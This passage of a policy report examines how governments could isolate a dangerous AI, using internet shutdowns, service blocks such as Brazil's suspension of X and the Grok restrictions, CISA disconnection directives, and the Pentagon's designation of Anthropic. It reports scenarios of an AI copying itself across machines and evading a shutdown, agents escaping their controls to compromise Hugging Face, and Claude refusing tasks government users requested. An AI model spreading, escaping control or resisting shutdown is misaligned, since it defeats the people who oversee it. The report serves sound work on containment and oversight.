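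The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its copies. Vermeer discusses three ways to attempt it:

| Target | What the United States would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Simultaneous control of nearly all the largest backbone networks | Most are probably based abroad |
| Domain names | Control of the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the top level of the Domain Name System | Three are based abroad, and stored copies of records would keep many lookups working for about a day |
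| Physical links | Disconnection of more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | There are too many sites, and private links and satellites would remain |

Egypt's government only had to order companies operating in Egypt to act, whereas the United States would have to compel companies and organisations in many other countries, probably without time to negotiate. Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the most practical target, because nine of the 12 root server operators are headquartered in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would take other routes. He also warns that a highly capable AI might find ways around a shutdown.

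Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had already reached, and coordinate that work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of essential industries. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes it more important to prevent such a crisis, and that governments should plan joint responses in advance.

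Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and he assumes an especially hard case. An AI that runs in one company's data centres would be much easier to isolate, so his pessimism about a global shutdown does not apply to every network measure.

### What a cut would leave running

Cutting a network separates an AI system from its users and from the outside systems it might act on, but the computers running the model stay on. If the AI is attacking other organisations, isolating it could end the attack and give engineers time to respond.

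The usual kinds of national shutdown are also badly suited to isolating a data centre. Data centres connect through fixed lines, so a Russian-style cut to mobile data would leave them online. IPinfo (2026) found that consumer access in Iran was almost gone, while state, academic and some commercial cloud networks were mostly at or above their earlier levels. Iran wanted to control what its people could read and send, so it had good reason to keep many servers connected.

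If the United States closed its international gateways as Iran did, the nurse in Lisbon would lose the translation assistant that runs in Virginia, but the model could still communicate with American hospitals, banks and power companies. To isolate it, officials would have to cut off the data centre itself, which would not require a national shutdown.

A shutdown would also cut off the people trying to stop the AI. Engineers who normally manage servers remotely would have to travel to them, and governments would find it harder to share information. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior US officials responded to a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as important, and a shutdown would make it harder for investigators in different countries to compare evidence.

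An allowlist could keep responders connected, but Russia's experience suggests that officials writing one during a crisis would leave out people they need. Besides the emergency services, the list would need to include the AI company's engineers, the data centre's operators and their contacts abroad, as well as the systems they use to log in. Officials would have to prepare and test it beforehand.

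AI companies are developing ways to stop the computation directly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI system has no single off switch because it runs across many machines. Companies are therefore experimenting with defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, and wants its shutdown procedures for severe problems to become fully autonomous.

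Such procedures work only on machines that the company still controls. A government facing a dangerous hosted model could leave the internet running and order the provider to use those procedures. In Vermeer's scenario, the AI has spread beyond any one company's machines, so no single provider could carry out the order. Cutting the network might slow the spread, but people would still have to find and clean each infected machine.

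## Orders blocking a single online service in Brazil, Turkey and elsewhere

According to The Wire, Access Now recorded 94 blocks of communications platforms in 40 countries in 2025, its highest annual total. These included 31 blocks of Facebook and 27 of WhatsApp.

Governments block services mainly as a sanction to force a company to obey an order, or to protect people from a service they consider dangerous. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia for the second reason. Officials often give both reasons, and the conditions for lifting a block are usually the best guide to which one mattered more.

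### How Brazil blocked X

Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, leads two inquiries into online threats to the country's democracy. On 7 August 2024 he ordered the social network X to block several accounts within two hours or be fined R$50,000 (about $8,900) a day. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the dispute began with accounts that had harassed a police officer working on the inquiries and published photographs of the officer's family. X did not obey the order on time, although Google and Meta met the deadlines for similar orders.

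Moraes describes what happened next in an opinion from Brazil's Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). A court official tried to reach X's legal representative, learned that he had left, and got no reply from his successor. On 16 August Moraes gave X's lawyers 24 hours to comply and threatened the company's administrator in Brazil with daily fines and arrest. X closed its Brazilian office the next day, saying it had to protect its staff, but kept the service available to Brazilians.

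X now had no one in Brazil who could receive an order. Moraes gave the company and its owner, Elon Musk, 24 hours to name a new representative, and the court published the summons on X. Brazil's bar association called this unprecedented in a later challenge at the Supremo Tribunal Federal. The deadline passed on the evening of 29 August without a reply.

On 30 August Moraes ordered the suspension of X throughout Brazil. The order had four main parts:

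- Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, had to put the suspension into effect immediately and report back within 24 hours.
- Apple and Google had five days to remove X from their app stores and stop it working on phones. They also had to remove VPN apps.
- Internet providers, phone companies and the operators of long-distance networks had five days to block X.
- Anyone who used a VPN or similar means to reach X faced a fine of R$50,000 a day.

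Moraes soon suspended his direct instructions to Apple, Google and the network companies, explaining that X might still comply and that he wanted to spare other businesses needless disruption. The block still went ahead through Anatel, which began notifying operators on the day of the order. Operators had to act as soon as Anatel notified them, according to Correio Braziliense (2024). Users lost access on 31 August.

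A panel of five Supreme Court justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. Justice Luiz Fux agreed but thought the VPN fine should not apply indiscriminately to people who had taken no part in the case, Brasil de Fato reported. In its *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024), the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil considered the suspension proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed the court, but objected to the fine.

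Moraes blocked X because it had disobeyed the court and because he feared that extremist groups would use it to spread disinformation before the municipal elections in October. His conditions for restoring service were that X comply with the court's orders, pay its fines and name a representative. He did not require X to moderate disinformation better, which suggests that he used the block mainly as a sanction for disobedience. Partido Novo, a right-wing party, argued in its own challenge at the Supremo Tribunal Federal that Moraes wanted to suppress his political opponents' views before the elections.

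A sanction for disobedience is easier to defend if the company could have contested the original order. Human Rights Watch criticised X for failing to appeal during the three weeks before the suspension. But the panel had apparently ruled that only the owners of blocked accounts could appeal such orders, according to the *GNI Statement on Brazil's Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups. The coalition also objected that Moraes was reviewing his own orders. Account holders can appeal an order only if they know about it, and Moraes had kept many of his orders secret.

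### The freeze on Starlink and the return of access in September

X had few assets left in Brazil, so Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's company SpaceX. He reasoned that the two businesses formed a single economic group under Musk's control, so each was liable for the other's fines. Starlink appealed, arguing that it was not part of the case, but Justice Cristiano Zanin refused to lift the freeze, as Fortune (2024) reported. Starlink, which was also one of the operators that had to block X, first told Anatel it would not do so while its money was frozen, then gave in a day later.

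On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the treasury, then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). The court could now collect fines without Musk's cooperation, at least while either company had money in Brazil.

Some Brazilians regained access to X on 18 September. The company had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare, which stands between users and a website's servers and hides the servers' addresses, as The Independent explained, while operators were still blocking X's old addresses. The providers' association Abrint told Reuters that X now shared addresses with banks and other large services, so blocking those addresses would cut off the other services too (Macao News (2024)).

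X attributed its brief return in Brazil to a change of network provider and called it inadvertent. An Abrint adviser said that, judging by the day's events, it appeared deliberate, according to the BBC's *X says brief return in Brazil after ban was 'inadvertent'*. Moraes fined X and Starlink again and extended his order to the network companies Cloudflare, Fastly and EdgeUno, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024). Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic from that of its other customers, and operators could then restore the block.

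Many hosted AI models use companies like Cloudflare. If Portugal wanted to block a translation assistant used by a nurse in Lisbon, it might need such a company's help to avoid cutting off unrelated websites.

### Why X gave in

X named a legal representative on 20 September and had blocked the accounts by the end of the month. Its fines came to R$28.6 million, including R$10 million for the two days of renewed access and R$300,000 for leaving the company without a representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024). X sent the payment to the wrong bank account, which delayed the service's return. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, two days after the first round of the elections, and some providers did not fully restore access until the next day (Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024)).

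It is hard to tell how much the block itself contributed to X's compliance. Human Rights Watch cites Brazilian reports that Musk backed down because of the effect on Starlink. Moraes had released Starlink's accounts a week before X named a representative, but Starlink remained exposed to further fines. Losing one of X's largest markets gave Musk another reason to comply. The anthropologist David Nemer, quoted by Global Voices, thought Brazil's value to X as a source of user data was important.

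The episode shows that a block can last long enough to work as a sanction, even against a company with no office in the country. But this company could comply within hours, anyone could check whether it had met the conditions, and the court had a second way to put pressure on the owner.

### Why earlier blocks of WhatsApp ended sooner

Brazilian judges had tried similar sanctions against WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016, when it failed to provide messages or user data for criminal investigations. Higher courts quickly overturned all three blocks.

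| Block | Ordered by | Planned length | Actual length | Ended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, December 2015 | A judge in São Paulo state | 48 hours | About 12 hours | A state appeal judge |
| WhatsApp, May 2016 | A judge in Sergipe | 72 hours | About a day | A state appeal judge |
| WhatsApp, July 2016 | A judge in Rio de Janeiro state | Until WhatsApp complied | A few hours | The president of the Supreme Court |
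| X, August 2024 | A Supreme Court justice | Until X complied | More than five weeks | The same justice, after X complied |

The judge who lifted the first WhatsApp block thought it unreasonable to make millions of users suffer for the company's inaction. Users of X could have made the same complaint in 2024. The clearest change was that the X order came from a member of Brazil's highest court, whereas local judges had issued the WhatsApp orders and a higher court could overrule them. Only his colleagues on the court could overrule the X order, and they supported him.

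The two companies also differed in how easily they could comply. WhatsApp said it did not have the messages that investigators wanted, and from April 2016 it encrypted users' messages so that only the people in a conversation could read them. X could easily suspend an account, but a block could not make WhatsApp hand over messages it did not have. Many more Brazilians depended on WhatsApp for everyday calls and messages, although X had tens of millions of users, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court panel unanimously upholds judge's decision to block X nationwide*.

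When Moraes blocked X, the Supreme Court had not settled whether judges could block a service for ignoring an order. Two justices had voted in 2020 to rule out blocks that punish companies for not handing over encrypted messages, and Moraes had then asked for more time to consider the case. To block X, he relied on Article 12 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which lists suspension among its penalties. Lawyers dispute whether the article allows a judge to suspend a whole platform for ignoring an order, because its penalties are for breaches of the law's privacy rules.

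Brazil's Supreme Court has since strengthened a different sanction, damages. In June 2025 it ruled that platforms must immediately remove some kinds of serious illegal content without waiting for a court order, and may have to pay damages if they ignore complaints about other illegal content, according to the Jakarta Post's *Brazil makes social media directly liable for illegal content* (2025). Unlike a block, damages leave the service running for everyone else, but a company that closes its local office can be slow to pay them too.

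### Turkey's Law 5651 and the Wikipedia block

In Turkey, officials can block a service before a judge considers the case. Law 5651, passed in 2007, lets the telecommunications regulator block certain kinds of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, by an administrative decision. A 2015 amendment, Article 8/A, added an urgent route for threats to national security, public order and several other interests. When Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017, this route worked as follows:

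1. The prime minister's office or a ministry asked the regulator to act. (The presidency has since taken over the prime minister's role.)
2. The regulator ordered the removal or blocking of the content, and the companies that received the order had four hours to comply.
3. The regulator sent its decision to a criminal judge within 24 hours.
4. The judge had 48 hours to rule, and the block lapsed if there was no ruling by then.

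Turkey's deadlines for judicial approval are shorter than India's for committee review, and a Turkish block lapses if the judge does not act. But a judge who approves a block does not have to set an end date. Turkish law allows a whole site to be blocked only where blocking individual pages is technically impossible or would not work.

On 29 April 2017 Turkey blocked every language edition of Wikipedia over passages in two English articles that linked the Turkish state to jihadist groups in Syria. Wikipedia encrypts its traffic, so internet operators could not see which page someone was reading or block the two articles alone. An Ankara judge approved the block, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, lost its first appeal.

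The block worked as a sanction, although the authorities justified it as a protective measure. They wanted Wikimedia to remove the content and indicated that the site could return if it did. Wikimedia refused because volunteers write the articles and decide what they contain. Volunteers edited the disputed passages over the following months, but the block remained.

The Constitutional Court ruled in December 2019, by ten votes to six, that the block violated freedom of expression. It found that the authorities had not given adequate reasons for restricting the whole site. Access returned on 15 January 2020, after more than two and a half years. The judge in Ankara had reviewed the block within days, but the court that examined the reasons closely took far longer. A company under a similar block might comply just to stay in business, and then no court would decide whether the order was lawful.

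Turkey can also slow a service down. Under a 2020 amendment to Law 5651, large social networks had to appoint a representative in the country. A company that refused faced two rounds of fines and then a ban on selling advertising. After that, a judge could cut its service's bandwidth by half, and eventually by up to 90 per cent. YouTube and Facebook appointed representatives, and Twitter followed in March 2021, after the advertising ban but before any throttling. Turkey thus obtained a local representative from Twitter, as Moraes later demanded from X, without cutting users off from the service.

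Turkish authorities have also restricted social media during crises, with much less warning. In February 2023, two days after earthquakes that killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, users had trouble reaching Twitter for about 12 hours while survivors were using it to ask for rescue. In March 2025, NetBlocks recorded about 42 hours of restrictions on several platforms after police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. These restrictions seemed intended to limit what people could read and organise during a tense period, and no company had to do anything specific before service returned.

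### Spain, Albania, Nepal and the United States

In March 2024 a Spanish judge, Santiago Pedraz, ordered operators to block Telegram in an attempt to obtain information. Television companies had complained that users were sharing their programmes on it, and the authorities in the British Virgin Islands, where Telegram is registered, had not answered his request for help identifying the people responsible. Three days after issuing the order, he suspended it and asked the police how it would affect users. He then dropped it as disproportionate, before operators had carried it out.

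Albania blocked TikTok to protect children. The prime minister, Edi Rama, announced the block in December 2024, a month after one teenager fatally stabbed another following an argument that began on social media. It took effect in March 2025 and was set to last one year, whereas Attal's block in New Caledonia had no end date. But it applied to adults as well as children, and opponents accused Rama of silencing criticism before the May 2025 election. Even with TikTok blocked, the boys could have continued their quarrel on another app.

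Nepal blocked 26 platforms on 4 September 2025, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had missed a deadline to register with the government. The block was purely a sanction to pressure the companies into registering, as TikTok already had, and any that did so could have regained access. Young people protested against the block and corruption on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the block that night under pressure from the protests, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day.

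Access Now also listed the United States for the first time in 2025, as The Wire noted. The most likely reason is TikTok's brief disappearance in January. Congress had passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for continuing to support the app. TikTok went offline late on 18 January, hours before the law took effect. It returned the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement.

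The TikTok law pressured the companies that store and distribute the app. It required nothing of network operators, so it was not a service block in the usual sense. Congress considered Chinese control of TikTok dangerous and meant the law as protection, but it also forced the owner to choose between selling the app and leaving the country. A government could pressure an AI provider in the same way, since many providers rent their servers from cloud companies.

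### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Grok was available on its own website and app and inside X. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block it, citing a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, Reuters). The communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems.

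Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand technical safeguards. According to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia*, the regulator found that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images and did not address the risks in the chatbot's design. It restricted access to Grok on 11 January until X introduced effective safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* records that the order cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. That section makes it an offence to send obscene or offensive content over a network.

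The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, and lifted it about a week later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Its regulator had met representatives of X two days earlier, and X confirmed that it had introduced the required safeguards (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026).

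Indonesia's block on Grok lasted three weeks, according to the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X Corp promised the ministry stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter policy enforcement, and incident-response procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The ministry restored service conditionally and said it could review the arrangement at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

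These blocks were mainly protective. The governments objected to what the model could produce and wanted the provider to change it. But the blocks also put pressure on the company. The news agency Bernama reported that Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters the length of the restriction would depend on how far X complied with Malaysian law. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* reported that the regulator had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings.

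The blocks may have made little difference to what X did. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January but did not block Grok. By 15 January X had announced that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). X announced this change, its main one, while regulators in several countries were pressing it and before Malaysia or Indonesia restored access. British users got the new safeguard without losing access to the chatbot. Ofcom kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

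The blocks were also hard to apply to the feature that caused the trouble. Fahmi said Malaysia was restricting only Grok, not X. Operators can block Grok's own website, but when someone uses the chatbot inside X, the request travels encrypted to X's servers along with that person's other X traffic, so operators cannot block it separately. Malaysia had to either block all of X or leave part of Grok accessible, unless X itself disabled the feature for Malaysian users. Similarly, a block on the assistant's website would not remove the model from the ward software at the nurse's hospital.

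Italy's data protection authority had acted more directly in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The order relied on OpenAI to comply and required nothing of network operators. OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from users in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

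Regulators can check from outside whether a company has added a privacy notice or named a representative. Checking that an AI model no longer produces a certain kind of image is harder, because users keep finding new ways to phrase a request. When Malaysia's regulator restored access, its statement relied on X's confirmation that the safeguards were in place. A regulator could instead test a large set of prompts before and after the change, and publish in advance the failure rate it would accept.

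## CISA directives telling US agencies to disconnect compromised systems

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order US federal civilian agencies to disconnect equipment that attackers have compromised. An agency normally wants the attackers out as much as CISA does, so it has much less reason to evade such an order than users of a blocked website have to evade the block.

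### What the law allows

Congress created the emergency power in December 2015, almost five years after S. 3480 lapsed. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" regarding the operation of an affected system. The directive must respond to a known or reasonably suspected security threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security. Another statute delegates this power to CISA's director, who does not need a judge's approval.

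CISA also issues binding operational directives, which usually set longer-term security requirements. For example, CISA maintains a list of vulnerabilities, and a 2021 directive required agencies to fix each one by its listed date. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, has more control over these directives than over emergency ones.

| | Emergency directive | Binding operational directive |
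|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat, vulnerability or incident that substantially threatens an agency's security | A threat, vulnerability or risk, with no requirement that it be substantial |
| Limits on the measure | The least intrusive means possible, for the shortest practicable period | No equivalent limit |
| Reasons and duration | DHS must state both | No equivalent requirement |
| OMB's role | Helps DHS set the procedures and receives immediate notice | Sets the policies that a directive must follow, and may revise or repeal one that conflicts with them |

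Federal civilian agencies must follow both kinds of directive. The law sets no fine for an agency that disobeys, but OMB can use the agency's technology budget to pressure it. Neither kind applies to defence and intelligence systems or to other "national security systems", such as those that control military forces.

CISA's directives cover private firms only when they run a system for an agency. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, told cloud companies holding federal information that a CISA directive applied to them (*Supplemental Direction v2*, 2024). But CISA addresses its order to the agency, which then has to get the company to act. An emergency directive can cover only the part of a company's system that serves the agency.

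If an attack is imminent and a directive would probably be too slow, the Secretary of Homeland Security can use DHS's intrusion-prevention tools to protect agency systems. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision, and must notify OMB and the affected agencies beforehand and Congress within seven days afterwards.

### Three orders to disconnect equipment

CISA ordered agencies to disconnect SolarWinds monitoring software in 2020, Ivanti remote-access gateways in 2024 and some Cisco firewalls in 2025.

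| | SolarWinds Orion | Ivanti gateways | Cisco firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attackers had put malicious code in the software | Attackers were getting round a temporary fix | Attackers were exploiting new flaws and altering the devices' permanent memory |
| Time allowed | Disconnect immediately and report by noon the next day | About two days | Immediately for compromised devices; five days for models losing the maker's support |
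| Evidence to preserve | Copies of memory or operating systems, if staff could make them at once | Hard-drive copies from compromised devices | Memory copies from all public-facing hardware of the affected type |
| Condition for return | CISA's permission, later with written conditions | Reset, rebuild, upgrade, and replace keys and passwords | Work with CISA to remove the attackers; no return for unsupported models |

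Agencies used Orion to monitor their networks, so malicious code in it could give attackers access to the systems that managed network traffic. On 13 December 2020 CISA issued *ED 21-01*, which CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* lists as its fifth emergency directive. According to the directive, disconnection was the only known way to reduce the danger. Agencies with suitable staff had to copy the memory of machines running Orion first, because switching off a computer erases it. The others had to disconnect immediately, even though they might lose evidence.

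CISA at first did not fully specify when agencies could reconnect Orion. It told them to wait for instructions even if SolarWinds released a fix. On 18 December it identified which versions contained the malicious code, and some of the versions it had ordered offline did not contain it.

The guidance of 6 January 2021 was much more specific. An agency could rebuild Orion if a forensic investigation showed that the malicious code had contacted the attackers but they had done nothing further, though it had to report the evidence to CISA first. If the attackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines disconnected until it consulted CISA. Any agency using Orion also had to run a version that the National Security Agency had examined and found free of the known malicious code, or a later one.

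The restoration condition was good because someone other than the supplier had checked the repair. But CISA warned that the attackers had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' development process and might know of other flaws. The check could show that one piece of code was gone, but it would have been harder to show that the software was safe.

CISA required each department's chief information officer to confirm by noon on 14 December that the equipment was offline, and to submit two more reports in January. There is little public evidence of how many departments met the first deadline.

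The Ivanti gateways let employees connect to their agency's network remotely. Ivanti disclosed two flaws in them on 10 January 2024. CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024), issued on 19 January, gave agencies until the end of 22 January to install a temporary fix. It then required them to run a tool that looked for signs of an attack, and to disconnect only the devices where the tool found them.

Attackers found ways around the temporary fix and the detection tool, so on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every affected gateway by the end of 2 February. CISA later disclosed that an intruder had accessed one of its own Ivanti devices between 23 and 26 January, after the deadline for the temporary fix but before the order to disconnect.

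CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* set out how to return a gateway to service. An agency had to save the gateway's settings, reset the device, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and restore the settings. It also had to replace the certificates, keys and passwords that attackers might have stolen. A technician could follow these steps without waiting for CISA to approve each device.

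Nine days later, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* warned that a sophisticated attacker might have installed code that could survive a factory reset, so an agency could have followed every step and still have an intruder in its network. CISA still required the reset, added a new security update, and told any agency that had not yet disconnected its gateways to do so immediately. The last instruction suggests that CISA was unsure whether every agency had met the deadline.

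CISA took a more selective approach to the Cisco firewalls. The attackers had altered memory that normally persists through restarts and upgrades, so an update alone might not remove them. *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, gave agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of each public-facing device and send it to CISA for analysis. If the analysis found a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately but leave it switched on, which preserved the remaining evidence.

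Agencies could keep using devices that showed no sign of compromise if Cisco still supported them and the agencies updated them. They had to permanently remove models whose support ended by 30 September. An agency that needed one of these for a critical mission could keep it temporarily, but had to update it, explain the need and plan its removal.

Agencies had to report all their affected devices, and what they had done about them, by 2 October. In guidance that November, CISA said agencies had reported some devices as patched when they were still running vulnerable software versions. Most of these agencies were probably trying to comply, so self-reporting can be unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive. A government that ordered an AI company to stop a model would need some way to check for itself that the model had stopped.

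CISA set no end date for the SolarWinds and Ivanti directives, and instead tied their end mainly to agencies finishing the required work. It formally closed the SolarWinds directive in January 2026, more than five years after issuing it, although agencies could use repaired versions of Orion for most of that time. The published text of the Cisco directive gives no duration, even though the law requires one.

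### When CISA orders patching or gradual replacement

CISA does not always tell agencies to disconnect systems that attackers are exploiting. In February 2026, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which manage the connections between an organisation's offices. Disconnecting these systems could have cut agencies' offices off from one another, and Cisco had a fix ready. In Emergency Directive 26-03, issued on 25 February, CISA told agencies to preserve logs and copies of the systems, install the update by 27 February, and search for intruders.

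Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued earlier that month, covers routers, firewalls and similar equipment whose makers no longer provide security updates. Agencies had three months to list the affected devices and up to 18 months to replace them. The risk from these devices will grow steadily, but most were not under known attack when CISA issued the directive, and agencies need time to buy and install replacements.

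Whether CISA orders agencies to disconnect a system seems to depend mainly on whether a reliable fix exists. It ordered them to disconnect Orion when there was no fix and the Ivanti gateways when the temporary fix failed. It let the SD-WAN systems keep running because agencies could patch them.

### The 2017 order to remove Kaspersky software

In September 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Antivirus software has extensive access to the computers it protects, and DHS feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's access to spy on agencies. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. DHS acted on a risk from the supplier and did not have to show that any particular agency had been compromised.

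DHS issued a binding operational directive that gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky software and 60 to plan its removal. They had to begin removing it after 90 days unless DHS told them otherwise. DHS let Kaspersky respond in the meantime, and kept the order after considering its response. In December, Congress passed a wider ban covering the whole federal government, including the Defense Department.

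Kaspersky challenged both the directive and Congress's ban. A federal district court dismissed its cases in May 2018, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in November. The courts held that the ban was a security measure and did not unconstitutionally punish the company. They dismissed the challenge to the directive because the ban would have kept Kaspersky's products out of federal systems even if the directive were cancelled. They therefore never decided whether DHS had enough evidence for the directive or had treated the company fairly.

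Kaspersky had complained that DHS gave it no chance to respond before issuing the directive. In 2019 Congress added a provision that DHS need not notify a private company before issuing a binding operational directive, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*. A supplier may therefore lose its federal customers without advance notice.

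The 2017 directive did not stop private customers from using Kaspersky. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software in the United States, under separate rules on technology from foreign adversaries.

### The attempt to remove Anthropic from federal use

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which allowed the department to exclude its products from defence systems and from contractors' defence work.

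CISA's directives do not cover defence systems, so Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, the defence statute 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the resulting designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the designation under the defence statute and on wider measures to cut the company off from the federal government. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. She permanently barred the administration from enforcing those measures.

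The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this wording required the government to show malice, but the majority disagreed, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after delivery, but the majority thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

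Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested. He reasoned that the department could not be sure a defence system relying on Claude would work when needed, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, rather than for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

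The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable for a weapon system. But the department could have addressed much of it by refusing to buy Claude for such systems, without restricting contractors. The reading is also very broad, since most software companies train, update or restrict what they sell. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

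The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing by seventeen former national security officials, who argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons later. They noted that he issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after publicly announcing the designation. The order of events supports their argument, though officials could have considered the security question before the announcement.

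The FASCSA designation remains in force despite the California ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Defence contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it, and stop using it on government work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. Based on three major cases since 2018, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

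An agency with a compromised Ivanti gateway had a list of repairs to make. Anthropic has no such list, because its dispute with the Defense Department is about who decides how the military may use the model. The company could probably satisfy the department only by accepting the contract term. The designation therefore pressures the company much as Brazil's block pressured X, whatever Hegseth's reasons for it.

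### Why the directives do little public harm, and what they cannot reach

CISA sends disconnection orders to agencies that it can identify and contact, and that are legally required to obey. The orders usually specify the product and version, so the rest of the agency's network can keep working. Agencies can often restore the equipment by following written instructions. People who lose service under an order to shut down a city's mobile network have none of these advantages.

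Disconnection causes some harm. Agencies without Orion could see less of what was happening on their networks, and employees who relied on an Ivanti gateway could lose remote access. After the intrusion into its own device, CISA took offline a system that chemical plants used to submit security information. Agencies do not routinely publish the problems disconnection causes, so there may have been other problems.

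These directives also work well partly because the agencies own the equipment. Suppose a US veterans' hospital used the same translation assistant as the nurse in Lisbon. CISA could order the Department of Veterans Affairs to disconnect its software from the model. The order could also cover any separate copy the provider ran for the department, but the commercial service the nurse uses would keep running.

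Private hospitals could also choose to disconnect. SC Media's *Disconnect or power down* noted that other firms might want to follow the SolarWinds order, even though it bound only government systems. CISA can encourage this by publishing its instructions. It also let outside organisations send in memory copies from their Cisco firewalls for analysis.

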